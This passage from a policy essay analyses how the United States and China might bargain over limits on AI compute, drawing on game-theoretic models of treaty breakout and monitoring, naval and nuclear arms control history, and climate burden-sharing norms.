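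Supporters of the controls can reply that if a country with a tenth of the compute falls steadily behind, its leaders will eventually notice. If both sides come to expect 95 to 5 in the leader's favor, their forecasts add up to 1 again, and both would accept anything from 63 to 97 percent of the compute for the leader. This is the best case for leverage, but it means that the follower would get its best terms by signing early, when it is most inclined to think that it doesn't need a treaty. By the time it changes its mind, the leader can ask for far more, and the world has run the risks of racing in the meantime.

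The controls also affect what each side thinks the other wants from a deal. In the Los Angeles Times report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what safety cooperation would look like from Beijing's side if the United States also restricted its access to the most advanced compute. The Commerce Department issued its November rules on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China also has leverage, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

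If the United States wants leverage, rented chips may be the wrong kind of access to cut off. It can end a rental contract, but it can't easily take back an H200 it has sold. A deal that promised China rented compute would therefore give it a benefit it would lose if the deal ended, although it would keep any system it had trained in the meantime. The November rules restrict rented chips but still allow licensed sales of the H200.

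### When the deal itself changes who would win

Two governments with identical forecasts can still fail to agree if the treaty would change the forecast. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that many destructive conflicts arise this way. A side that expects to grow stronger can promise to respect today's terms, but it can't bind itself to keep that promise once it has the power to demand better ones. If the coming shift in power is large compared with the losses both would avoid by not fighting, the declining side may prefer to fight while it is still ahead.

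The problem is worse when the thing being divided is a source of power. Fearon's 1995 article described the Soviet demand in 1939 for islands and territory near Leningrad. Finland feared that giving them up would make it less able to resist the next demand, and the two countries went to war. Compute is similar, because the follower could race with the chips that a treaty allows it.

In the worked example, Nash's 70 to 30 limits would let the follower build up to about 43 units. Suppose that a race starting from there would end 70 to 30 instead of 80 to 20. The leader's fallback is now 0.42 and the follower's 0.18. If the follower reopens the talks, Nash's solution gives limits of about 63 to 37. Once the follower has built up to those, it can reopen the talks again and get 59 to 41. Each treaty improves its position for the next, and the limits approach parity, which is worth 0.45 to the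 leader, less than the 0.48 it could have had by racing at the start.

If only the final terms matter, a leader that foresees this will refuse the first treaty, even though it would have signed a 70 to 30 deal that lasted. The follower loses too, because it would have been better off if it could have credibly promised to stop at 43 units. A freeze avoids the problem by not letting the follower build, but the follower in the example would rather race than accept a freeze.

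### How long each side would have to respond

A treaty can also alter the fallbacks by changing how quickly a cheat could win. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research, and either can secretly break the pause. The follower starts six months behind. It progresses through its own research and through *diffusion*, the spread of ideas from the leader, which closes about 10.6 percent of the gap each month. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, so a follower that breaks the pause needs 12 months to catch a halted leader instead of six.

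The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice a secret programme and restart. Chips keep accumulating, with compute doubling every six months in the model, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The leader has 12 months if the programme starts when the pause does, but 8.6 if it starts a year in and 5.7 if it starts two years in, even though the leader's visible advantage hasn't changed.

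Gan then asked how much monitoring would make cheating unprofitable. Each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a breakout that the other doesn't answer, and 1.0 from an open race. If inspectors uncover a breakout at an average rate of $m$ times a month and the time to respond is $w$ months, they catch a cheat in time with probability $1-e^{-mw}$. A cheat whom they catch gets the open race. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

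$$m\ge\frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{3.2-1.0}{2.5-1.0}\approx\frac{0.383}{w}.$$

With 12 months to respond, 0.032 findings a month is enough. Inspectors would then have only about a one-in-three chance of catching a breakout in time, and a government worried about missing one would want far more findings. At Gan's assumed price for monitoring, neither country would pay for more than 0.056 findings a month, because beyond that it would do better to race. The agreement therefore holds only while there are at least 6.9 months to respond, which is true for the first 18.9 months of the pause. Halving the price of monitoring would let the agreement last through month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from ever starting.

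An agreement is harder to reach when the two countries have equal compute. A follower that has the leader's compute but is still six months behind, and that relies entirely on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12.0. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, or 0.087 findings a month, which is more than either country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement would become possible again. So once the follower has built up to an equal ceiling, the treaty would need much cheaper or more intrusive inspection than one that kept the gap in compute.

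An unequal settlement also has a weakness in the same model, because cooperation can't last as long. Gan assumed that mutual restraint divides control over AI in the same way that a contested race would. When that division is equal, cooperation can last 18.9 months. If the leader would get 55 percent, it can last only 10.8 months, and at 60 percent only 2.9. As the leader's share grows, the follower has less to gain from restraint and just as much to gain from a successful breakout, so it is more tempted to cheat, though its chips still determine how fast it could do so.

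A riskier race widened the range of acceptable deals in the simple payoff example, but it can also make cheating harder to deter. Gan's agreement depends on the leader's threat to resume the race if it catches the follower cheating, and a leader that thinks the race would almost certainly end in catastrophe would rather let the follower win. When Gan used the much higher risks of the scenario on which the model is based, with an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, no amount of monitoring could deter cheating for the first six months. Cooperation was possible only from month 6.1, when safety research had made the threat believable again, to month 10.4.

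Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and presents none of the dates as estimates. The clock matters only if temporarily overtaking a paused rival is valuable in itself. In the main calibration, a follower that breaks out at the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced systems first.

### Making the deal reversible

The scenario behind Gan's risks comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. In its *Plan A* (2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They pause in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. If the deal fails, data centres built after it was made are destroyed, so that neither side can use the treaty to build up for a race.

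A provision that destroys everything built since the signing if the treaty collapses could make a leader accept terms it would otherwise refuse. Suppose that racing carries a 50 percent risk, so the leader's fallback is worth 0.40 to it, and that an equal ceiling would be worth 0.45. Suppose also that the treaty has a 30 percent chance of collapsing after the follower has caught up in compute, which would give each side an even chance of winning the race that followed. That race would be worth 0.25 to the leader, so parity is worth $0.7\times0.45+0.3\times0.25=0.39$ on average, and the leader refuses. With the provision, a collapse would return the leader to a race worth 0.40, so parity would be worth about 0.435 and the leader would sign. The provision would also stop the follower from repeatedly reopening the talks, because it would lose the chips that had strengthened its position if it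 walked out.

The provision would be hard to enforce because the two sides would have to carry it out just after their agreement had broken down. In this example the follower would get 0.25 from the race if it kept its new data centres and 0.10 if it lost them, so it would have good reason to refuse. The provision is more believable if the leader can destroy the data centres itself, for instance because they are in places where it could easily disable them. A Chinese government would have to accept that vulnerability in advance. It would also worry that the leader might cause the treaty to collapse. If the leader came to think that racing carried only a 30 percent risk, it would expect 0.56 from the original race and 0.45 from parity. It could then leave the treaty and wipe out the follower's gains at the same time.

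Destroying buildings under the provision would restore the leader's advantage in chips but perhaps not its advantage in knowledge. The follower would keep what its researchers had learned, and it could hide copies of the systems it had trained. In Gan's calibration, about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas and the rest from its own research. Plan A would spread the leader's ideas faster, because it makes research transparent during the pause so that each side can check the other.

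## When have rivals accepted unequal arms limits?

The United States and China have never signed a treaty that sets numerical limits on both countries' arms. Other rivals have done so for battleships, missiles and tanks, and their negotiators often spent years on the choice between equal and proportional limits. Twice, a great power accepted a lower limit than its rival, Japan for battleships in 1922 and the United States for missiles in 1972. Each had an advantage elsewhere that made the lower limit tolerable, and each later insisted on equality.

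| Talks | What each side wanted | What they agreed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, Washington, 1921–22 | United States: 60% of its own tonnage for Japan. Japan: 70% | 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits ended with 1936 |
| Missiles, SALT I, 1969–72 | United States: a halt to Soviet building. Soviet Union: a count that included American aircraft in Europe | A freeze at about 1,710 American launchers and 2,358 Soviet ones | Equal limits replaced it in the next round |
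| Missiles and bombers, Vladivostok, 1974 | United States: equal totals. Soviet Union: extra missiles to offset British and French ones | 2,400 each, up to 1,320 of them with multiple warheads | Became SALT II in 1979, which the Senate never approved |
| Troops in Central Europe, 1973–89 | NATO: a common ceiling. Warsaw Pact: equal reductions | Nothing | New talks replaced these in 1989 |
| Tanks and other heavy weapons, CFE, 1989–90 | Both: equal ceilings | 20,000 tanks for each alliance, and caps on four other types of weapon | Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023 |
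| Nuclear warheads, since 2019 | United States: limits that include China. China: the United States must first come down to its level | Nothing | China has stayed out |

### Battleships

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships that they had trouble paying for. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, called the naval powers to a conference in Washington. On the opening day he astonished the delegates by proposing that they stop building for ten years, scrap dozens of ships and keep the rest in a ratio of 5 for the United States, 5 for Britain and 3 for Japan. He argued that the ratio reflected the existing fleets, with unfinished ships counted in part. Japanese experts left out the unfinished ships and calculated that Japan already had about 70 percent of American strength.

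Japan's navy had a military reason for wanting 70 percent. Its planners thought that an attacking fleet crossing the Pacific would need to be about one and a half times as strong as the defenders. At a ratio of 10 to 7 the American fleet would fall just short of that, and at 10 to 6 it would exceed it. American planners made much the same calculation, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, so they held out for 60 percent. Under the treaty's final caps, as listed by the reference publisher EBSCO, the disputed 10 percent came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size.

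Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, accepted 60 percent over the protests of his own officers. He argued that Japan needed good relations with the United States and healthy public finances. In return, he asked the Americans and British to limit the defences of their bases in the Western Pacific, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* recounts. A fleet without strong forward bases would be much less dangerous by the time it reached Japan, so these limits restored some of the security Japan lost through the ratio. Hughes gave up little, because he didn't expect Congress to pay for those bases anyway.

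Each government's prospects in a building race explain much of the result. Britain had had the strongest navy for a century, yet it accepted equality with the United States. Its economy had shrunk by 9.7 percent in 1921, and according to The National Interest, its leaders feared that the Americans would outbuild them unless Britain spent overwhelming sums. A leading power that expects to be overtaken has good reason to accept parity. Japan had even less chance of keeping up. The United States had the industry to outbuild both, but Hughes couldn't be sure that Congress would fund the ships, since Senator William Borah had led a campaign there for naval cuts.

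The Americans also knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept, because a codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, according to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence* history series. Hughes could therefore insist on 60, confident that Japan would sign, without making a more generous offer to avoid a race.

*The U.S. Stops the March to War*, on the website of the military historian Bevin Alexander, instead gives most of the credit to Hughes's surprise opening. That would fit Schelling's experiment with letters, in which most players chose whichever one somebody had already proposed. Hughes's numbers did become the ones everyone else had to argue against. But Japan's government had privately decided that it could accept 60 percent, so the proposal might well have succeeded without the surprise. Salience and power both favored the same number in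 1922, so we can't tell from the conference alone which mattered more.

At a conference in London in 1930, Japan asked for 70 percent again, and after nearly two months of argument it got 60 percent for heavy cruisers and about 70 percent for smaller ships. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. It then demanded a "common upper limit", the same maximum for every navy, and walked out in January 1936 when the Americans and the British refused. By then Japan had built nearly everything the treaties allowed it, while the United States had let its own fleet fall well short of its limits. The power explanation predicts that a side that has gained ground will demand better terms, and Japan did. But when it gave up on the ratio, it demanded equality rather than 75 or 80 percent.

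The ratio had lasted almost 15 years. Japan fared badly in the race it chose instead, as American shipyards outbuilt Japan's several times over during the Second World War.

### Missiles

SALT I froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and on submarines for five years. Each side could replace some old launchers with new ones at sea, which brought the limits to 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, or about 1.4 to 1 in the Soviet Union's favour. That ratio roughly reflected where the two programmes stood when both sides agreed to stop, and was not chosen for its own sake.

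The American government could accept the smaller number because launchers were a poor measure of strength. The agreement left out long-range bombers, of which the United States had about three times as many. It also didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and the Americans were well ahead there too. Their fallback was worse than the deal, because the Soviet Union was adding launchers every year and the United States wasn't, so the gap would have grown without a freeze.

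Many in Congress still disliked the numbers. Senator Henry Jackson attached an amendment to the resolution approving the agreement, urging the president not to accept a future treaty that would leave the United States with lower levels than the Soviet Union. (The Senate took a similar position on climate treaties in the 1997 Byrd–Hagel resolution.) Henry Kissinger, who ran the negotiations, would have preferred a deal that gave the Soviet Union more launchers and the United States more missiles with multiple warheads. After the amendment, such a deal would have been hard to get through the Senate. When President Gerald Ford met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev at Vladivostok in November 1974, they agreed on equal totals for both sides.

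To agree on equal limits, the two sides had to change what they counted. The new total included bombers, which favoured the Americans, and Brezhnev stopped asking for compensation for American aircraft in Europe and for British and French missiles. Existing plans largely determined how high the equal limits were set. The limit of 1,320 on missiles with multiple warheads, for example, was close to what the United States already planned to build.

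Of the three explanations, domestic ratification fits this case best. The balance of forces changed little between 1972 and 1974, and an equal split was as conspicuous in 1972 as in 1974. What changed was mainly that Congress had made clear what it would refuse. But equal limits weren't enough to get a treaty through the Senate. President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put off SALT II after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the two sides largely kept to the unratified treaty's limits until 1986.

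Every later treaty between Washington and Moscow on long-range nuclear weapons set equal limits, down to New START in 2010, which expired in February 2026. The limits were equal even in the treaties of the 1990s and early 2000s, when Russia's economy had collapsed and the United States could easily have outbuilt it. Parity survived that shift in power, as we would expect if its salience held it in place.

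New START would have been a harder test of parity if the United States had wanted more weapons, but it didn't. *Focal Points in Arms Control* (Troitskiy 2015), an essay by a Russian scholar of international relations, reports that neither side thought it was giving up much by accepting the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. It also reports that Russia wanted parity for its own sake, while the United States tended to see its own superiority as fair. In 2010 the Obama administration wrote that strict numerical parity was no longer as compelling as in the Cold War, but that large disparities could still worry both sides and America's allies. So parity may have lasted partly because it no longer required either side to give up much.

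This history would be awkward for an American negotiator who wanted a ratio for compute. Congress endorsed the principle that a great power shouldn't accept a lower limit than its rival, and Chinese negotiators could cite that principle in response.

### Two kinds of equality in Europe

In talks that opened in Vienna in 1973, NATO and the Warsaw Pact both asked for equality. NATO wanted the two sides to end up with the same number of troops in Central Europe, while the Pact wanted them to make the same reductions. These proposals would have had the same result only if the two sides had started with equal numbers, but NATO estimated that it had about 777,000 ground troops in the area and the Pact had 925,000.

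| Proposal | NATO's cut | The Pact's cut | The Pact's remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling of 700,000 | 77,000 | 225,000 | None |
| 10% off each side | 78,000 | 92,000 | 133,000 |
| 77,000 off each side | 77,000 | 77,000 | 148,000 |

NATO would give up about the same under all three proposals. They differ in how much the Pact would give up, which is why NATO insisted on the ceiling and the Pact on equal reductions. Each side could call the other's proposal unfair, since a common ceiling would make the Pact cut nearly three times as many troops as NATO, and equal cuts would make the Pact's advantage permanent. In an agreement on compute, the United States would be in the Pact's position and China in NATO's.

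Moscow's fallback gave it little reason to compromise. It had the larger army, and it could hope that Congress would bring American soldiers home without asking for anything in return, as Senator Mike Mansfield had been urging for years. NATO governments wanted talks partly to head off that pressure.

In 1978 the Warsaw Pact accepted the common ceiling of 700,000 in principle, but the talks continued for more than another decade without result. The Pact had already presented its own troop figures, which showed the two alliances as nearly level. NATO believed that the Pact had about 150,000 more soldiers than it admitted. On the Pact's figures, a common ceiling would require almost equal cuts, which the Pact had wanted all along. It could therefore accept NATO's principle and keep its own position by disputing the count.

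Troitskiy writes that Mikhail Gorbachev accepted parity in 1988 because he had concluded that the Soviet forces in Eastern Europe were excessive and unaffordable. In November 1990, the two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited each to 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals. It also set equal limits on armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. By the Warsaw Pact's own count in early 1989, it had 59,470 tanks and NATO had 30,690, so it would have to give up almost four tanks for each one that NATO gave up. Gorbachev had accepted a similar imbalance in the 1987 treaty that abolished both sides' missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Under that treaty, the Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

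These are the clearest examples of a side accepting much larger cuts than its rival to reach an equal result. Equality was easy to explain, and Western governments had demanded it for 15 years. But it was just as conspicuous in 1973, when they demanded it without success, so salience can't explain the timing. The Soviet Union gave up its advantage when it could no longer afford to keep it, as one would expect if power decided the outcome. The need for ratification in the West may also have shaped the formula, because any NATO government would have found it hard to defend a treaty that left the Pact with more tanks.

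The CFE treaty set equal limits for NATO and the Warsaw Pact and led to the destruction of tens of thousands of weapons. But the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and several of its former members later joined NATO, so the equal limits no longer fit Europe's alliances. Before signing, the Soviet Union had also moved thousands of tanks east of the Urals, where the limits didn't apply. A compute treaty that counted chips by location would similarly encourage states to move chips to data centres in third countries.

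### China and the nuclear talks

The closest precedent for limits on compute may be a negotiation that never started. After the United States left the treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, the Trump administration wanted China to join any agreement to follow New START. China had about 320 warheads by independent estimates, and the United States had about 3,800 in its military stockpile. That ratio, roughly 12 to 1, is not far from the American lead in compute.

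In July 2020 Fu Cong, who headed the arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry, said China would be happy to join the talks the next day if the United States came down to its level, but that he knew this wouldn't happen. He was in effect asking for an equal ceiling at China's level, which would have required the United States to scrap more than nine-tenths of its nuclear stockpile.

Some American proposals also call for equal limits, but at a very different level. *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?* (Cooper 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, recommends a treaty setting equal limits for the United States, Russia and China at or below current American levels. A limit near the American level would let China build many more weapons than it had, while Fu's condition would let it build none.

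China's fallback explains its refusal better than any attachment to a principle. China has been expanding its arsenal, to an estimated 600 or so warheads by 2025, while the United States has mostly replaced old weapons one for one. Cooper argues that rivals have little reason to negotiate limits on an arms race if they are the only ones racing, and that a country that sees its weakness as temporary will be stubborn even if it does negotiate. He therefore wants the United States to begin a small build-up, starting with 25 to 50 more warheads on existing missiles, so that China and Russia expect to gain less from continuing to expand. He thinks a similar approach helped produce the main Cold War treaties, but concedes that cause and effect are hard to establish. If he is right about China's expectations, China would do better to negotiate later, when it is closer to parity. A country that was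 behind in chips but expected to catch up would reason the same way.

China had lived with a much smaller nuclear arsenal than the superpowers for decades without any treaty. Troitskiy argues that this was because China only wanted enough weapons to retaliate against cities, while the superpowers planned to destroy each other's missiles and so needed many more. Once a country can do unacceptable damage in return, extra warheads on the other side matter less, so an unequal ratio is easier to accept. Nobody knows whether there is a similar point beyond which a rival's extra compute matters less. If there isn't, China's tolerance of nuclear inferiority is a poor guide to what it would accept for AI.

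Troitskiy describes two arguments that were popular in Moscow and Washington. One was that a superpower couldn't have fewer weapons than the smaller nuclear powers combined, and the other was that it needed ten times as many as any one of them. Both led to a minimum of about 1,000 deployed warheads, which Russian officials mentioned as the lowest figure they could consider while the smaller powers stayed out of the talks. China's build-up has since made a ten-to-one nuclear margin over it unrealistic. Representative Moolenaar wants the same margin for compute.

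In a chapter of *Trilateral Arms Control?* (Kühn, Arbatov and colleagues, 2020), the Chinese scholar Tong Zhao argued for China's participation in trilateral arms control. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, question the common view that states want arms control only when they are roughly equal. They urge the United States to consider unequal deals and to decide what it would offer in return, including limits on missile defence, which American negotiators have long refused to discuss. Katō made this kind of trade in 1922, when Japan accepted fewer ships in exchange for weaker American bases. In a deal on compute, the obvious thing to offer would be access to chips.

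### Do the numbers follow once the principle is settled?

Troitskiy reviewed many arms control negotiations to see how much focal points had helped. He concluded that agreeing on numbers is rarely the hard part. The parties often disagree about which principle should apply, but once they settle that, they tend to agree on the numbers fairly easily (Troitskiy 2019). He also found that treaties based on an agreed principle tend to be more stable.

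The CFE treaty is his best example. Talks in Vienna had failed for 15 years, but after Gorbachev accepted parity, the two sides needed only about two years to agree on limits for five kinds of weapon. Vladivostok also fits, since two leaders could settle the totals at a single summit once both had accepted that the totals would be equal.

The Pact's concession in 1978 did not end the deadlock. The parties had agreed on a principle and even on a number, but they still disagreed about how many troops the Pact had. Similarly, in 1922 Hughes and the Japanese both argued from existing strength but got different ratios because they counted unfinished ships differently. Settling the principle first seems to work only when the parties also agree on the facts it applies to. The wide range of estimates for China's compute is therefore a serious obstacle, particularly to proportional limits.

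A principle that both sides accept may still be challenged later. Troitskiy's 2015 essay distinguishes focal points that stand alone from those that compete with a principle based on a different idea of justice, as equal cuts compete with equal ceilings. When there is a competing principle, a party can always reopen the question by appealing to it. Troitskiy thinks these agreements are more likely to be challenged later, although some have lasted for decades. The naval ratio faced a competing principle from the beginning, because many Japanese officers never stopped regarding the ratio as a mark of inferiority. Parity in compute would face one too, since the leader could always argue that limits should reflect what each side had built.

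Sometimes negotiators compromise between two principles. Under the treaty that bans all nuclear tests, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council have to approve an inspection of a suspected test. Troitskiy explains that some countries wanted to require half the votes (about 25) and others two-thirds (about 34), and they settled near the middle.

The best-known evidence on durability comes from civil wars. In *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements*, Druckman and Albin (2011) had coders rate how central each of four principles was to the terms of 16 peace agreements, mostly from the early 1990s: equality, proportionality, compensation for past harm, and need. They then compared the ratings with how well the parties had carried out each agreement. They left Rwanda out of the main analysis because its president had signed under pressure and the fair terms had no effect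 in practice.

Equality had a correlation of 0.76 with successful implementation (1 would be a perfect correlation), compared with 0.16 for compensation and 0.10 each for proportionality and need. The result for equality stayed about the same when the researchers controlled for the other principles and when they added Rwanda back in. They suggest that equality can reassure parties that distrust each other and give them a sense of solidarity.

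This is weaker support for a follower that wants parity than it seems. Proportionality played any part in only five of the 16 agreements, so the study is a weak test of how well proportional terms last, and those five did slightly better on average than the other 11. Similar strength may also explain the result, since evenly matched parties probably find it easier both to write equal terms and to keep them. And a civil war usually ends with both sides living under one government, where equality often means equal rights or cabinet seats, whereas the United States and China would remain separate rivals with separate stocks of chips.

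*Bargaining over Weapons* examined 20 arms control negotiations, half between two parties and half among several. Fair terms were associated with more substantial agreements only when several parties took part. In the two-party talks, fair procedure mattered instead, though half of the cases accounted for most of that effect. The study measured how much the talks achieved, not how long the results lasted, so it doesn't contradict the findings on peace agreements. But talks between the United States and China would be two-party talks about weapons or something like them, and there is little evidence that equal terms help in such talks.

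### Can governments count AI the way they counted battleships?

Some critics instead conclude from the naval treaty that the United States shouldn't sign limits of any kind. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the treaty helped the country willing to abandon it. In its account, the treaty powers spent years designing their fleets around the limits, and then Japan left in 1934 and started building without restriction. R Street supports dialogue with China about AI, including crisis channels, but not binding limits.

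Japan gained less from leaving the treaty than this suggests. Its notice of withdrawal ran for two years, so the limits still applied until the end of 1936, and Congress had already authorised a build-up of the American fleet in 1934. Japan secretly built some cruisers above the permitted weight. But the treaty had held the United States to a ratio of 5 to 3, and in the race that followed, the American advantage was much larger. If the treaty harmed the United States, it was mainly because Congress didn't pay for all the ships the treaty allowed.

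The naval treaty limited the number of battleships but set only a maximum size for cruisers, so the navies competed by building cruisers, and the London conference of 1930 had to limit those too. A cap on compute would probably also push both countries towards whatever it didn't cover, such as better training methods or copying the other side's systems. Since Chinese companies have had the most practice at working with fewer chips, an equal ceiling might favour China at first.

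R Street also claims that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because the number of parameters in a model (its adjustable internal numbers) does not track what it can do. That is a good objection to limits on the models themselves, but proposals to limit compute would count chips instead. Chips are an imperfect measure of AI, but tonnage was also an imperfect measure of naval power, which is why the treaty also limited the size of ships and guns.

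Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, also object to counting chips. They argue that the "count-and-cap" approach of arms control was never meant for a general-purpose technology like AI. In their view, the competition is over hours of computing, trained models, engineers and electricity, none of which can be inspected or capped. They say that Claude 4.7, an AI system, largely wrote the section containing this argument, based on a conversation with one of them. They also think China would cheat on any agreement and, as the follower, would benefit from slowing everyone else down.

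They would rather have the United States deny China access to chips, cloud computing and chip-making tools. But denying access also depends on knowing where the chips go. They mention a fraud case in Singapore over servers with restricted chips, and Chinese organisations that sought access to such chips through cloud services. Those leaks would undermine export controls as much as they would undermine a treaty. If the American government could close them well enough to make the controls work, it would have much of the information it needed for a count.

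Cheating hasn't always ended arms agreements. Egel and Vaynman point out that the Soviet Union violated both SALT II and the 1972 treaty on missile defences without ending either, and that the two sides negotiated new treaties before those violations were resolved. Dodge and Hochberg would answer that the Soviet Union gained every year that it cheated while the Americans complied. Whether the Soviet case applies to AI depends on how quickly a cheat could build a decisive lead. One extra warhead probably mattered less in a stockpile of thousands than a secret data centre would in a close AI race.

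The critics have a stronger point about the civilian value of AI. Accepting fewer battleships saved Japan money that it could spend on the rest of its economy, which was one of Katō's arguments for signing. A country that accepted less compute would give up some economic growth as well as military strength. This makes an unequal limit on compute harder to accept than one on battleships, which Japan's navy already found hard to bear.

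Inspections may be harder to agree on than the limits themselves. Troitskiy notes that negotiators have often argued more about how to verify a treaty than about its limits. New START allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year, all at military or related sites. A limit on compute would also need inspectors in commercial data centres, where companies keep their customers' data and their own trained systems.

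## What do climate negotiations show about rival ideas of fairness?

Arms negotiators mostly argued over two principles, equal limits and limits that reflect existing strength. Climate negotiators have had more principles to choose from, because nearly 200 countries take part and they differ enormously in wealth, population and emissions. They have argued for more than 30 years about how to share out a limit on greenhouse gases. Researchers have also surveyed people, including more than 2,000 Americans and Chinese, about which rules they prefer.

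### Five ways to share out a limit

Most proposals rest on one of a few norms of fairness. Ringius, Torvanger and Underdal (2002), in *Burden Sharing and Fairness Principles in International Climate Policy*, classified these norms, and later researchers turned them into formulas. Suppose governments agree to limit world emissions to $C$, at a total cost of $K$. For country $i$, let $E_i$ be its present emissions, $P_i$ its population, $Y_i$ its GDP and $H_i$ its total past emissions. Letters without the $i$ are world totals.

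| Norm | What country $i$ gets or pays | Who tends to do well |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | May emit $C\times E_i/E$ | Countries that emit a lot now |
| Equal percentage cuts | May emit $(1-x)\times E_i$ | Countries that emit a lot now |
| Equal emissions per person | May emit $C\times P_i/P$ | Populous countries with low emissions |
| Ability to pay | Pays $K\times Y_i/Y$ | Poor countries |
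| Historical responsibility | Pays $K\times H_i/H$ | Countries that industrialised late |

Grandfathering and equal percentage cuts give each country the same limit if they use the same base year and global cap, because cutting every country by the same percentage leaves their shares unchanged. But grandfathering presents the limit as a right to keep what a country already has, while an equal cut presents it as a shared sacrifice. A country that wanted to keep a tenfold lead in compute would do better to propose equal cuts than to claim a right to ten times as many chips.

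Three of the norms divide permission to emit, and two divide the cost of cutting. This difference matters less if countries can trade their permits. A country with few permits can buy more from one with plenty, so the cuts happen wherever they are cheapest and the norm determines only who pays for them.

### Norms in the treaties

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emissions targets only for industrialised countries. This followed historical responsibility and ability to pay, since those countries had put most of the extra carbon into the air and could best afford to cut. Their targets were roughly equal percentage cuts, with exceptions for countries that could negotiate them. The European Union agreed to cut its emissions by 8 percent from 1990 levels, the United States by 7 and Japan by 6. Russia could stay at its 1990 level, while Australia could exceed its own by 8 percent and Iceland by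 10. The European Union then divided its target unequally among its members, so that Germany had to cut its emissions by 21 percent while Portugal could increase its by 27.

The choice of 1990 as the base year mattered as much as the percentages. Russia's emissions had fallen by more than a third since then because its economy had collapsed, so a freeze at the 1990 level left it with a large unused allowance that it could sell. American emissions had grown, so a cut of 7 percent from the 1990 level meant emitting roughly 30 percent less than projected. The date chosen for a freeze on compute would have the same kind of effect.

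In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution. The resolution opposed signing any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting scheduled limits for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

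The Jackson amendment on nuclear arms asked only that American levels be no lower than the rival's. An equal ceiling on compute at the leader's present 100 units would pass both that test and the one in the Senate's 1997 climate resolution, because the United States would have no less than China and both would face limits from the same day. A ceiling of 50 would satisfy the Jackson amendment, but the United States would have to cut while China went on building, which is close to what the Senate objected to in 1997. Neither resolution binds anyone today, though both show which arguments have worked on senators.

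Some negotiators wanted to move gradually from grandfathering to equal emissions per person. The Global Commons Institute, a small British group, called this "contraction and convergence" in the 1990s. World emissions would shrink to a safe level, while each country's share would slide from its present one to its share of the world's population by an agreed date:

$$s_i=(1-w)\frac{E_i}{E}+w\frac{P_i}{P}$$

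Here $w$ rises from 0 at the start to 1 on the date of convergence. Several developing countries liked the idea, but no treaty adopted it. If the United States and China applied the formula to their compute, starting from 7 to 1, the American share of their combined compute would fall from about 88 percent to 20 percent. On a 20-year schedule, the two countries would have equal shares in the twelfth year. A government that valued parity would see no reason to continue past that point, although equal shares per person would require it.

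Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping avoided choosing a norm of fairness. In November 2014 they announced that the United States intended to cut its emissions to 26–28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025, while China, which then emitted less than half as much per person, intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030. Because the pledges were different in kind, neither president had to defend a ratio, and each could describe his own side's pledge as fair. Critics in Washington could still compare the pledges. Mitch McConnell, soon to become Senate majority leader, complained that the deal required China to do nothing for 16 years.

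The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended this approach to almost every country. Each country chooses its own target and updates it every five years, and the treaty has no rule for how the targets should compare. This brought in countries that would have rejected any common formula, but the United Nations has found that the pledges together fall well short of the treaty's temperature goal. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

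Researchers still can't give a single answer to what each country's fair contribution under the Paris Agreement would be. *A principle-based framework to determine countries' fair warming contributions to the Paris Agreement*, published in 2025, used three combinations of legal principles and found that the carbon each country had left to emit depended on the combination and on which emissions were counted.

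Self-chosen limits on compute would be easy to agree on but would probably achieve little, because each government could choose a number above what it already planned to build. Even a modest climate pledge brings some benefit to a country's neighbours, but in an AI race, a limit that doesn't slow the other side does nothing to reduce the danger.

### People tend to favour the rule that suits their country

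In 2004, Lange, Löschel and colleagues e-mailed about 1,500 people involved in climate policy and got 230 replies (*On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, 2009). They asked how strongly each of four parties would support various equity norms. They also used a model to estimate what each norm would cost each party in 2020 if the world cut its emissions by 15 percent.

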